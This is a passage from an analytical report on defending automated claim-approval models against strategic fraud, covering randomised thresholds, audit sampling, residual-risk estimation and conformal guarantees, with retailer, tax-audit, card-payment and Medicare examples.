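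The number of ordinary claims the retailer receives doubles with every 0.02 increase in score, so more of them lie in the upper half of the range, where the random threshold sometimes holds back claims that a fixed 0.90 would have approved. The review queue would therefore grow from 20,000 claims a week to about 22,300, slightly more than the 22,000 that staff can handle. With a fixed threshold of 0.95, it would grow to about 38,600. Drawing one threshold a week for everybody would make the queue swing between about 16,700 and 38,600, so a separate draw for each claim is much easier to staff.

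The draw would deter only some of the retailer's attackers. At the same prices as before, altering a claim would be unprofitable if its natural score were 0.80 or lower, up from 0.75. Attackers would still raise all bad claims between 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.95, where they would be harder to spot because there are many more ordinary claims.

A range at least 0.15 wide would satisfy Braverman and Garg's condition and remove the incentive to alter claims. But the wider the range, the more bad claims pass by luck. With enough staff, the retailer could avoid both problems by sending every claim in the range to review. Alkarmi and colleagues show that abstaining optimally never increases the organisation's loss, and that it can deter manipulation when altering an input takes enough effort or money.

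### Why retries undo the draw

The organisation Geary and Gouk describe makes a new draw every time it classifies something. This is a serious flaw if people can resubmit, because an attacker can alter a claim once and then submit it repeatedly. A claim that scores 0.90 passes each draw 50% of the time, so its chance of passing at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Free retries can make the random threshold weaker than the fixed one. Raising the claim from 0.70 to 0.86 costs 16c and gives it a 10% chance of passing on each draw, so the chance of passing at least once in 22 tries is about 90%. The attack is therefore profitable once G exceeds about 18c, whereas the fixed threshold of 0.90 deterred everyone whose G was below 20c.

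The draw should therefore stay the same for each item or person. The retailer could calculate it from the order number and a secret key, so that every claim for the same order is checked against the same threshold. Resubmitting an unchanged claim would then achieve nothing. An attacker could still raise the score little by little until the claim passed, so the retailer would also need to limit the number of attempts.

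Fixing the draw per person has a different weakness. A fraudster with ten accounts gets ten draws, and the lowest would average about 0.86. Once the fraudster finds the account with the lenient threshold, they can use it repeatedly. Fixing the draw per order avoids this, because each new draw requires a new purchase. Applicants can also get several draws by applying to several organisations. If three lenders each approve a bad application half the time and draw independently, an applicant who tries all three has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one loan.

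### Announcing the draw

The retailer could instead announce each draw before the customer files a claim, and some theory favours this. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study an organisation that handles one applicant at a time and learns the correct answer after each decision. They count its extra mistakes, meaning those beyond what the best fixed rule would make. Earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues had shown that these may grow in proportion to the number of applicants if the organisation hides its draw. If it reveals the draw, they can grow more slowly. Hutton and colleagues improve the guarantee so that four times as many applicants lead to only about twice as many extra mistakes.

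Revealing the draw helps the organisation learn. In one algorithm, the organisation occasionally announces that it will accept everybody. Applicants then have no reason to alter their inputs, so the organisation sees their unaltered features and can discard rules that would have misclassified them. A retailer could not realistically announce that it would pay the next claim whatever it contained, and it seldom learns which of the claims it paid were bad.

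Randomness stops helping if the process runs for long enough. Hutton and colleagues prove that, when some rule would make no mistakes, the known minimum number of mistakes for fixed rules eventually applies to random rules too. That minimum grows with the number of ways each applicant can change their appearance.

In the retailer's example, revealing the draw would weaken deterrence. The attacker with a gain of 22c never alters the claim if the draw stays secret, but would alter it whenever the announced threshold was 0.92 or lower, which happens 70% of the time. The guarantee for revealed draws is about how fast an organisation learns in the worst case, so it doesn't determine what a retailer should do about an attacker whose costs it already knows.

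### Equal scores, different outcomes

A random threshold treats some honest people differently by chance alone. If two customers file valid claims that both score 0.90, the retailer might pay one immediately and send the other to review. Both had the same chance of immediate payment, but that may not satisfy the customer who has to wait. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulations could prevent the use of random classifiers and argue that these regulations may need rethinking.

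Fixed thresholds have a fairness problem of their own. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In their formula, F(x) is the decision for a person with features x, E is the average over the random draws, and M is a limit that the organisation chooses:

|E[F(x₁)] − E[F(x₂)]| ≤ M × distance between x₁ and x₂

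They prove that a fixed threshold breaks this rule for any M, under mild conditions on the score. The break occurs below the threshold, at the score where trying to reach it stops being worthwhile. Suppose each 0.01 also takes honest customers $20 worth of time and trouble, and the refund is again worth $300. A customer who starts at 0.751 will put in nearly $300 worth of effort to collect enough evidence to reach 0.90 and be approved. One who starts at 0.749 has an almost identical claim but won't try, and so won't be approved.

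Drawing the threshold at random from a range solves this, as long as no small part of the range is too likely. If a difference of 0.01 may change the chance of approval by at most 10 percentage points, the range must be at least 0.10 wide. A similar limit keeps the difference in costs small. Within these limits, Zuo and Khalili use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the distribution with the fewest errors.

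However, their model assumes that people know the drawn threshold when they decide how much effort to make. With a secret draw between 0.85 and 0.95, customers whose scores start above 0.80 would raise them to 0.95 and those below would give up, so the sharp break would return, but at 0.80. An organisation may therefore have to choose between the deterrence of a secret draw and the fairness of an announced one, unless it makes the range wide enough that nobody gains from raising their score.

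How much this matters depends on what happens to the people who lose the draw. They suffer little harm if a retailer reviews their claims within a day, but far more if a lender rejects them outright. A review that takes months may be almost as bad as a rejection.

### Random checks near a card's limit

Chip-card payments already use a random rule of this kind. A shop's terminal can approve a small payment offline, without contacting the bank that issued the card. Under EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems* (October 2022), the technical standard for chip cards, terminals normally refer payments at or above a "floor limit" to the bank. They also refer some smaller payments at random, picking those near the limit more often.

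The card network chooses a starting amount, a basic rate for payments below it, and a maximum rate for payments just under the limit. Between the starting amount and the limit, the rate rises in a straight line:

rate = basic rate + (maximum rate − basic rate) × (amount − start) / (limit − start)

In this example, the limit is 100, the starting amount is 50, the basic rate is 10% and the maximum rate is 60%. For a payment of 95, the fraction is 45/50, or 0.9, so the rate is 10% + 50% × 0.9 = 55%. The last column of the table shows what a thief with a stolen card would get on average from one payment, assuming the bank stops every payment it reviews.

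| Payment | Chance that the terminal asks the bank | Thief's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 27 |
| 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 70 | 30% | 49 |
| 95 | 55% | 43 |
| 99 | 59% | 41 |

Without random checks, the thief would choose 99 and keep all of it. With a flat check rate of 10%, 99 would still be the best choice and would bring in 89 on average. The rising rate moves the best choice down to 70 and cuts the average gain to 49. It also reduces the incentive to bunch just below the limit, since every amount from 50 to 90 brings in between 45 and 49.

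The obvious way around the rule is to make several smaller payments. EMVCo allows a terminal to keep a short log of approved payments and add the latest one on the same card to the current amount, so two payments of 50 would reach the limit of 100. The card also counts payments since it last went online, and the terminal starts an online check after too many in a row.

Making a new random draw for each attempt is less dangerous here than at the retailer, because payments selected by the draw go to the bank. If the bank knows the card is stolen, it can refuse the payment and block the card, which stops the thief from retrying. The formula can also be public, because the terminal generates a new random number for each payment. But the standard gives no figures on fraud before and after the rule, and it doesn't require random selection on terminals that always or never go online.

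### When publishing the line raises tax

Most tax authorities keep the rules for choosing audits secret, but Italy disclosed them to small firms and the self-employed. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) studied more than 26 million files submitted between 2007 and 2016 under this system, called Sector Studies. Just before each tax season, the authority gave firms software that calculated their threshold, the revenue a business like theirs should have. A firm that declared at least this amount was exempt from audits under the system.

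Many firms bunched just above the threshold. Bunching was stronger where other evidence, such as unpaid property tax and anonymous reports of cheating, pointed to more evasion, so at least some of these firms had probably earned more than they declared.

A reform phased in from 2011 gave better protection to firms above the threshold and promised closer attention to those below it. Firms that had been above the threshold became less compliant because they had less to fear, while firms that had been below it declared more. In the sectors covered by the reform, average reported revenue rose by around 12% over six years and reported profits by 16.2%.

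Disclosing the threshold can lead some firms to report more and others to report less. Suppose the threshold is €85,000 for two firms that, without knowing the rule, would report €80,000 and €90,000. After disclosure, the first might raise its report to €85,000 while the second lowers its report to €87,000, increasing the total by €2,000. If enough firms were like the second, disclosure would reduce the total.

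Firms already knew where the threshold was before 2011, so the 16.2% measures the effect of a larger reward for crossing it. To compare disclosure with secrecy, Di Gregorio and colleagues rely on a model of risk-neutral firms. In that model, if widening the gap in audit risk raises total reported income, the published threshold was already doing better than a secret rule that gave every firm the same chance of an audit. No group of firms faced a secret rule, so the evidence for disclosure itself is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the reform.

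Publishing the threshold can work for tax because a firm that moves up to it declares more income and pays more tax. The authority gets some of the extra revenue it wanted even from a dishonest firm that stops exactly at the threshold. A fraudster who raises a refund claim's score from 0.80 to 0.90 spends $200 on the disguise, but none of that money goes to the retailer, which still loses the full $300. Publishing the retailer's threshold would only save the fraudster from having to find it.

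Publishing a threshold is safer when the threshold directly limits the harm. If the retailer announced that it automatically paid only refunds of up to $40, a fraudster who stayed within that limit would take less. This works only if the retailer adds up each customer's claims, as the card terminal does with split payments.

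## Auditing a sample of approved items

Drawing the threshold at random changes which claims the retailer approves, but nobody checks a claim after it is approved. In an audit, the retailer picks some approved claims at random and a person checks them. The audit rate is the chance that an approved claim is checked. If this rate is above zero at every score, a fraudster can't rule out a check by raising a claim's score.

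Audits can deter people from filing bad claims, detect the ones they file anyway, and supply labels (verdicts on approved claims) for retraining the model. A design that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others. Audits deter only people who know about them and have something to lose, but they can also detect bad claims from people who don't know about them. Labels have to come from every kind of claim, including those that look perfectly safe.

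### When an audit rate deters

The calculation is the same as for the overloaded review queue. Let r be the audit rate, G the gain from a bad claim that nobody checks, and F the loss if an auditor catches it before the retailer pays. Fraud is profitable on average if

(1 − r) × G > r × F

so to deter it, the retailer needs

r ≥ G / (G + F)

Suppose a long-standing customer could gain $50 from a false claim but would lose $450 in store credit and other benefits if the retailer closed the account. An audit rate of 50 / 500, or 10%, is enough. If the fraudster instead uses a throwaway account that cost $5, the rate has to be 50 / 55, or 91%. The retailer would then be reviewing almost everything and might as well give up automatic approval.

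For a shaped claim, F includes the money spent on shaping it. The table uses the earlier figures of $300 for a refund and $20 for each 0.01 added to the score.

| Natural score | Cost of reaching 0.90 | Gain if nobody checks | Audit rate needed if only the disguise is lost | Audit rate needed if the fraudster also loses $450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $200 | $100 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.85 | $100 | $200 | 67% | 27% |
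| 0.89 | $20 | $280 | 93% | 37% |

Bad claims that almost pass unaltered are the hardest to deter, because they need so little disguise. The retailer's staff can review 22,000 claims a week and already receive 20,000, which leaves time for about 2,000 audits, a rate of 2.5%. This rate is too low to deter fraud in any row of the table. Even the fraudster who gains only $100 would have to lose $3,900 when caught to be deterred.

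If the audit comes after the money has gone, the fraudster keeps G even when caught, so the retailer needs a rate of at least G / F. For the long-standing customer, this is 11% instead of 10%. For the throwaway account, no rate is high enough, because a fraudster caught every time would still be $45 ahead. Audits can therefore deter people whom the retailer can identify and penalise, but with disposable accounts they mainly detect fraud.

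The economic model of tax evasion uses the same reasoning. Alm, Jackson and McKee, in *The Effects of Communication Among Taxpayers on Compliance*, tested it on students who earned money in a laboratory and chose how much to declare. Anyone caught hiding income paid 1.5 times the missing tax, so in their model hiding is profitable on average at any audit rate below 1 / 1.5, or 67%. The rates in the experiment were only 5% to 40%, but students still tended to declare more as the rate rose. Audits may therefore deter some people at rates well below 67%, though a fraud ring that files hundreds of claims probably considers average profit more carefully than a student does.

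In some sessions, the students also learned how many members of their group of eight had been audited in the previous round. In preliminary results, this lowered honesty. One possible reason is that at a 5% rate, a group of eight has no audits in about two rounds out of three, which makes the risk look smaller than it is. A retailer that wants to deter fraud may do better to announce that it audits approved claims than to publish how many it checked last week.

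### What tax audits do to later returns

The Norwegian Tax Administration tested the deterrent effect of audits in 2013 by auditing a random 15,000 of about 310,000 taxpayers selected for their large deductions. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) compared what the audited and unaudited taxpayers claimed afterwards, excluding the self-employed. Over the next four years, the audited group claimed an average of 6,707 kroner less per person in total. This was more than the immediate effect of the audit, which had removed about 4,500 kroner per person more than routine checks did. The later effect faded from more than 2,000 kroner a year to just over 1,000.

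The effect also depended on a risk score, the estimated chance that a taxpayer's deductions were not legitimate. The effect was close to zero for scores below 0.25 and almost 18,000 kroner for scores above 0.75. The administration usually contacted people only if it found a problem, so most of those with acceptable deductions never knew about the audit and could not change their behaviour in response.

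For the 2014 tax year, the administration audited everyone whose risk score was above a threshold, about 6,500 people. Løyland and colleagues compared taxpayers just above the threshold with those just below it. The taxpayers above it claimed about 21,000 kroner less over the next three years, which fits the result for high scores in the random audit. Scores did not bunch at the threshold. Taxpayers could hardly have aimed for it, because the score combined almost 50 characteristics and the threshold depended on how many audits the administration could carry out.

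Each audit cost about 1,330 kroner. Løyland and colleagues estimate that, counting the later effect, auditing anyone with a risk score above 0.2 would bring in more than it cost, but the administration's threshold was above 0.75. An agency that sets its threshold to fit its staff numbers can miss many worthwhile checks.

Cheap audits don't always deter. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) studied self-employed Americans, most of whom the tax authority had selected by risk. A face-to-face audit cost an average of $6,418, and an audit by post cost $564. The table compares the tax that audited people reported afterwards with the tax reported by similar people who had no audit.

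| Type of audit | Started before the next return | Started after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 42% higher over two years | 21% higher |
| By post | 3% lower in the first year, 6% lower in the second | 26% higher |

Laboratory studies have found a similar fall in honesty after an audit. Researchers call it the bomb-crater effect, after the mistaken belief that a second bomb won't fall in the same place. But the effect doesn't explain why only the early postal audits backfired, and Beer and colleagues found no clear cause. In a survey they cite, most people who had gone through a postal audit said they had not been audited. The comparison is also weaker than the Norwegian one, because the authority chose whom to audit, so the researchers had to match audited taxpayers with similar unaudited ones.

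Everyone in these studies had a lasting identity. A Norwegian wage earner, for example, can't discard a tax record and file as somebody else the next year. The results therefore support deterrence for identifiable people, but they don't show how audits affect the use of throwaway accounts.

### What a week of audits finds

The 400 shaped claims may well come from throwaway accounts, so the retailer has to find them. A uniform audit gives every approved claim the same chance of being checked. At a rate of 1%, staff check 804 of the 80,400 approved claims and can expect 4 of those to be shaped. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%.

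The checks cost $2,412 a week, while stopping four refunds saves only $1,200. The audit is still worthwhile, because the attack costs the retailer $120,000 a week and might not be reported by anyone else. A false refund has no victim apart from the retailer, unlike a stolen payment, which the cardholder disputes.

The retailer could find more with a stratified audit, which divides claims into groups and sets a separate rate for each. All the shaped claims are in the threshold band, which holds only about 5% of approved claims. The table compares three ways to allocate 804 checks. Its last column assumes that the attackers have learned of the plan and moved their claims just above the band.

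| Checks in the band | Checks elsewhere | Shaped claims found if they are in the band | Shaped claims found if they have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 760 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 | 404 | 36 | 2 |
| 804 | 0 | 73 | 0 |

Checking only the band works best until the attackers move their claims out of it, and then it finds nothing. If the retailer makes 404 checks outside the band, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the moved claims. Those checks also cover ordinary bad claims, 70 of which score above the band.

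### How far to favour the band

Moving out of the band costs the attackers something too. Raising a claim from 0.90 to 0.92 costs $40. If auditors stop bad claims before payment, moving is worthwhile only when

300 × (audit rate in the band − audit rate elsewhere) > 40

The difference therefore has to exceed 13.3 percentage points. With 400 checks in the band, the retailer checks 9.1% of claims inside it and 0.5% outside, a difference of only 8.6 points, so the attackers do better to stay. The retailer could put up to about 595 of its 804 checks in the band before the attackers had a reason to leave, and would then expect to find 54 shaped claims.

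A heavier penalty would make attackers more willing to move. If a caught fraudster also lost an account worth $200, moving would be worthwhile once the difference between the rates exceeded 40 / 500, or 8 points. Placing 400 checks in the band already creates a larger difference than that. The retailer doesn't know its attackers' costs, so it shouldn't set the rates this precisely. A sensible plan keeps a substantial share of checks outside the band and changes the split from time to time.

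Computer security researchers have studied similar choices as games between an auditor and an attacker. In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), Yan and colleagues consider an organisation whose databases produce more alerts about suspicious activity than its staff can investigate. The auditor commits to a limit on the effort spent on each type of alert and to a random order for investigating the types, because a fixed order would let attackers choose whatever came last. Attackers then choose their targets with that policy in mind. In tests on credit card application data, policies that allowed for the attackers' response did better than policies that ignored it.

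Caspi, Goldin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions*, ask how a tax authority should use a model's predictions to set audit rates. Auditing the largest predicted evasion first is not always best. Raising a group's audit rate recovers unpaid tax, but it also takes staff time and burdens the people audited. The authority also has to count how the higher rate changes what the whole group reports, including members who are never audited.

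In their model, the authority also has information that taxpayers can't see, such as reports from third parties, so taxpayers can only estimate their risk of an audit by averaging over what the authority might know. Suppose the retailer raises the audit rate by 10 points for claims that don't match the courier's records. A fraudster who thinks there is a 50% chance of a mismatch will see the risk as 5 points higher, and can't avoid the increase by choosing a different score, as they could if it applied only to a band of scores.

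### From one bad claim to the rest

After finding one shaped claim, the retailer can look for others that share its bank account, delivery address, device or photograph. This helps less the better the attacker has separated the accounts. The table assumes a uniform 1% audit and that finding one shaped claim reveals every claim in its linked group.

| How the 400 claims are linked | Claims the retailer can expect to uncover |
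|---|---|
| One group of 400 | 393 |
| 40 groups of 10 | 38 |
| No links | 4 |

Linking accounts can also restore some deterrence. Each account may be worth only $5, but a ring has much more to lose if one detected fraud would lose it all 400 refunds. This works only if the retailer can still stop or recover the payments. The ring can respond with separate addresses, devices and bank accounts, which makes the fraud more expensive.

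Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65, has moved in this direction. *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct* (LaPointe, 2026) describes a rule that lets regulators revoke a healthcare provider's right to bill the programme in more circumstances, including when its parent company breaks federal rules. A penalty on the owner matters more if the owner can't just set up another company. But GAO's *Medicare*, a November 2026 audit report, found that medical equipment suppliers could potentially get around the screening of new suppliers.

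A shared detail does not prove fraud, because students in one residence may share an address and an internet connection, and a popular parcel locker may serve hundreds of customers. A shared detail should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic refusal.

### When the auditor is wrong

A disguise that deceives a model may also deceive an auditor who sees the same photograph. If auditors recognise only 70% of the shaped claims they check, a 1% audit finds 2.8 on average instead of 4, and the chance of finding at least one falls only to 94%. Deterrence suffers more, because the audit rate needed to deter the long-standing customer rises from 10% to 14%.

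Wrong accusations can be a bigger problem. Of the 804 claims in the uniform audit, about 799 are sound. If auditors wrongly call 1% of these bad, they make 8 false findings and only 3 or 4 correct ones, so most of the customers the retailer accuses would be innocent. In the threshold band, where shaped claims are much more common, 400 checks would give about 26 correct findings and 4 false ones.

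Blind re-review can reveal both false accusations and missed bad claims. A second auditor checks a sample of the same claims without seeing the first verdict or the approval score, since a tired reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 might assume that nothing is wrong. The sample has to include claims that the first auditor passed, because re-checking only the accusations would protect innocent customers but wouldn't show how many bad claims the first auditor missed.

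Two auditors can still make the same mistake. If each independently misses 30% of shaped claims, both will miss only 9%. But if the same forged receipt deceives both, the second review adds nothing. The retailer can test for this by adding claims it knows are bad and counting how many the auditors catch.

### Labels for the next model

The Norwegian tax administration ran its 2013 audit mainly to collect labels. It adjusted the tax returns of 20.4% of the people in the random sample, compared with 5.6% of those outside it, who went through only the routine checks. This means the routine checks caught only about a quarter of the people with a problem. They did better by value, removing about 45% as much in deductions per person as the audit did, because the cases they caught were larger. A model trained only on those cases would have had little chance to learn about the ones the checks missed.

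The administration trained its model on the results of the random audit and, from 2015, used the model's scores to choose whom to audit. But labels from 2013 describe how people behaved that year, so an organisation whose adversaries adapt needs new labels regularly.

The retailer would collect labeled examples of bad claims slowly, because in an ordinary week a 1% audit finds fewer than one on average, or about 42 a year. Extra checks in the threshold band would supply more during an attack, but the retailer would have to correct for oversampling that band when it retrained the model. Mistaken labels can also do lasting damage, because if an auditor marks a shaped claim as sound, the next model may learn to treat the disguise as a sign of honesty.

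### Medicare's yearly sample

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service, has one of the largest programmes for auditing paid claims. Each year the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, draws a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims. An independent contractor requests the medical records and checks whether each payment met Medicare's rules. If the provider sends no records, the payment counts as improper. CMS can recover overpayments that the reviewers find.

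CMS (2026) puts improper payments in fiscal year 2025 at $28.83 billion, or 6.55% of payments. That total includes underpayments and claims with missing paperwork as well as money that Medicare should not have paid.

Medicare processed many of the sampled claims without a person looking at them. CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) groups the sampled items by the kind of review they received before the audit. In Part B, which includes doctors' services and laboratory tests, 18,900 sampled items had received no review, and 20% of them contained errors. Another 6,044 had received automated review, and 7.2% contained errors. Only 30 had received a routine or complex review, the kinds that involve a person.

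The 20% is not a national error rate, because it is a share of items rather than dollars and the sample overrepresents some services by design. The gap between 20% and 7.2% also doesn't show that automated review prevents errors, because the two groups may contain different services and the second includes items for which Medicare's software had denied payment.

A large sample shows which kinds of claims have the most errors. From 1996 to 2002, Medicare's auditors checked only about 6,000 claims a year, too few to give separate rates for different services or contractors. In the 2025 sample, 36% of inpatient claims from skilled nursing facilities contained errors, compared with 3.4% of claims from kidney dialysis clinics. Missing or inadequate documents were the most common problem at the nursing facilities.

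The sample is too small to deter much by itself. Traditional Medicare covers about 34 million people, and CMS checks roughly one claim a year for every 900 people covered. The results also arrive late, since the 2025 figures cover claims submitted between July 2023 and June 2024. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that other contractors carry out targeted audits and investigate suspicious claims. So Medicare uses its random sample mainly to measure errors and relies on other checks to catch offenders.

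CMS warns that its figure is not a fraud rate and that fraud may remain among the payments counted as correct. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British detective, explained why in his book *License to Steal* (1996). Automated claims systems check whether a claim is complete, consistent and payable under the rules, and a careful fraudster can submit a claim for an invented treatment that meets all three conditions. Asking the provider for records may not expose the fraud, because a fraudster can invent those too. Sparrow argued that audits meant to measure fraud have to check whether the treatment took place, for example by contacting the patient.

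A retailer's auditors need evidence other than the customer's own description and photos, such as the courier's account of whether the parcel arrived damaged, or the returned item itself.

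## Measuring the harm that still gets through

Audits find some of the bad claims that the retailer approved, and the retailer must then estimate how many the audits missed. The residual risk is the harm that remains in the auto-approved set after all checks.

### Counts, rates and money

An operator can express residual risk as a number of bad items, a share of approved items or a sum of money. These measures can rank the same systems differently. In this invented example, each gate is best on one measure.

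| Gate | Claims approved unread | Bad claims among them | Rate | Average loss | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 80 | 0.10% | $300 | $24,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 60 | 0.15% | $500 | $30,000 |
| C | 50,000 | 100 | 0.20% | $50 | $5,000 |

Gate A has the lowest rate, gate B lets through the fewest bad claims, and gate C loses the least money.

A rate can also fall while the harm stays the same. The 400 shaped claims make up 0.5% of the 80,400 approved claims in the retailer's bad week. If a sale brought in another 80,000 sound claims, the shaped claims would make up only 0.25%, but the retailer would still lose $120,000 to them. On an advertising platform, the total loss should include what scam victims lose.

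### What 804 checks can show

Suppose staff check 804 claims, a random 1% of those approved in the bad week, and find five bad ones. The estimated rate is 5/804, or 0.62%, which suggests about 500 bad claims among all those approved. The true number is 480, but the retailer doesn't know that. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.45%, or about 160 to 1,160 claims. If the true rate were 1.45%, an audit of this size would find five or fewer bad claims only 2.5% of the time.

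This estimate is too imprecise for a budget, but it is enough to raise an alarm. If 0.1% of approved claims are bad, as in an ordinary week, an audit of this size would find five or more bad claims only about once in 700 weeks.

Finding nothing doesn't mean that nothing is there. If a share b of approved claims is bad, the chance that m random checks all come back clean is (1 − b)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

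b = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For 804 checks, b is 0.37%, or about 300 claims worth $90,000. More weeks of clean audits at the same audit rate don't lower this limit for any one week. Ten clean weeks lower the limit on the average rate to 0.037%, but that applies to ten times as many claims, so the total is still about 300, and all of them could have come in the same week. Raising the audit rate to 2.5% lowers the limit to about 120 claims.

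These limits hold whatever the attackers do, as long as they can't predict or influence which claims staff will check. The calculation makes no assumption about how people file claims, because its only randomness comes from the retailer's random draw. It does assume that staff correctly judge every claim they check.

### When some claims are more likely to be checked

In the split design from the previous section, staff check 400 of the 4,400 claims in the threshold band and 404 of the 76,000 elsewhere. On average they find 37 bad claims in the band. If the retailer ignored the unequal sampling rates, it would divide 37 by 804 and conclude that 4.6% of its approved claims, or 3,700, were bad.

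The correction weights each find by one over its audit rate, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A find in the band stands for 4,400 / 400 = 11 claims, and a find elsewhere stands for 76,000 / 404, or about 188. The table assumes that staff make exactly 37 finds in the band.

| Finds elsewhere | How often this happens | Estimated bad claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% of weeks | 407 |
| 1 | 26% | 595 |
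| 2 | 5% | 783 |

Over many weeks the estimates average about 480, which is correct, but a single find outside the band adds 188 to an estimate. The typical error is about 130 claims, compared with 220 for the uniform audit. If the attackers moved out of the band, the typical error would rise to about 300, because almost every find would then add 188.

The usual formula for error bars can mislead when staff find nothing outside the band. It treats that part as known to be clean and gives an interval of roughly 290 to 530. But even after 404 clean checks, there could still be about 560 bad claims there. A cautious upper limit for both parts is about 1,240, slightly higher than the 1,160 from the uniform audit. The split design gives better estimates while the attackers stay in the band, but it offers less protection against unexpected bad claims elsewhere.

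Estimates of the money lost are even less stable, because finding one bad $2,000 refund outside the band would add $376,000 to the total. Financial auditors deal with this by making the audit rate proportional to the amount. If the retailer checked $300 refunds at a rate of 1% and $2,000 refunds at 6.7%, each bad refund it found would add about $30,000 to the total.

### Promises about future claims

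An audit measures claims that the retailer has already approved. Other methods choose the threshold so that future errors stay within a limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with past items whose correct answers are known. They try a series of thresholds, calculate the upper limit on the error rate above each one, and search for the loosest threshold that meets the target. Trying several thresholds gives luck more chances to produce a good result, so each one has to pass a stricter test. The promise is:

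probability that selective risk exceeds the target < δ

With δ at 0.1% and a target error rate of 1%, the method accepted 79% of new CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.92% of them. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96%.

Verifying a very low target takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of its approved claims are bad, the retailer would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no bad ones. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain no bad claims only 5% of the time.

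Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the average loss instead. Suppose the loss is 1 for a bad claim that the gate approves and 0 for any other claim. With n past claims and a limit α, the retailer picks the lowest threshold for which this holds there and at every higher threshold:

(bad claims approved + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

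With 9,999 past claims and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold may let through at most nine bad ones. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next claim being bad. The limit applies on average over the possible sets of past claims, so an unlucky set can lead to a threshold that lets through more bad claims than the limit allows.

The limit also applies to bad approvals as a share of all claims, whereas selective risk is their share of approved claims. If the gate approves 80% of claims, 0.1% of all claims is 0.125% of those approved. The basic method can't limit selective risk directly because it needs a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, and selective risk can increase. For example, if one of ten approved claims is bad and a higher threshold removes five good ones, selective risk goes from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by an arbitrary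 amount when the loss can increase with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such losses, including in selective image classification, for procedures that are stable enough.

An average can also be low even when a few weeks are disastrous. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. This measure matters more to a business that one large fraud could ruin.

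### Where an attacker breaks the promise

All these guarantees assume that new items come from the same source as past ones, and fraudsters who aim for the threshold break that assumption. More precisely, conformal methods need the items to be exchangeable, meaning that a new item is equally likely to appear anywhere among the old ones.

In an ordinary week, 80 of the retailer's 100,000 claims (0.08%) are bad and approved, which is within a limit of 0.1%. The 400 shaped claims raise this to 480 of 100,400 (0.48%), almost five times the limit.

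One mistake is enough for this, because an adversary who finds an input that the model gets wrong can repeat it, as *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out. The past data may include only one such claim in 10,000, so the promise allows for it, but nothing limits how many copies the adversary can send.

Some guarantees allow for a change in the mix of items. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the total variation distance between the old and new mixes to the limit on the loss. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any event. The shaped claims are 0.4% of the week's claims, so the distance is at most 0.4% and the limit becomes 0.1% + 0.4% = 0.5%, just above the actual loss of 0.48%. But to calculate this limit, the retailer would have to know the size of the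 attack, which is what it wanted to find out.

*Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes that items with the same features are as likely to be bad as in the past data, and that no kind of item has become more than a fixed number of times as common. Adversaries violate the first assumption if they make bad claims look exactly like honest ones, and the second if they make them look like nothing in the past data. The method's rule that rejecting everything never counts as meeting the risk target is still useful to operators.

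### What protection costs in coverage

Some guarantees are possible for attacked inputs if the attacker can change them only slightly. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each past loss with the worst loss that an allowed change could cause, then choose the threshold as before. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how the strength of the attack used in choosing the threshold affects how well the guarantee holds later.

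Finding the worst case for a large model usually takes about 2,000 runs on noisy copies of each input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce this to 51 runs, but they allow false approvals on up to 5% of all inputs. In a false approval, an attack has changed the model's answer and the test still accepts it.

On ImageNet photographs, one model accepted 73% of images when the attacker could change nothing. This fell to 56% when the total change could be up to 0.14, and to 29% at 0.5, which is as much as altering one colour value of one pixel by half its range. At 0.75, the standard version of the test accepted nothing. Coverage fell just as steeply when the model sorted news texts by topic and the attacker could insert tokens:

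| Tokens the attacker may insert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts accepted | 100% | 70.7% | 45.2% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Fraudsters can write as much as they like in the damage description, so a promise about five tokens does little to protect the retailer. The 5% limit is also far too loose, since it would allow 5,000 false approvals among 100,000 claims. Zargarbashi and colleagues also assume that the attacker alters inputs but doesn't choose the originals, whereas fraudsters write the originals too. If the model already rates a bad claim as sound, the test can approve it without counting an error, because no alteration changed the answer.

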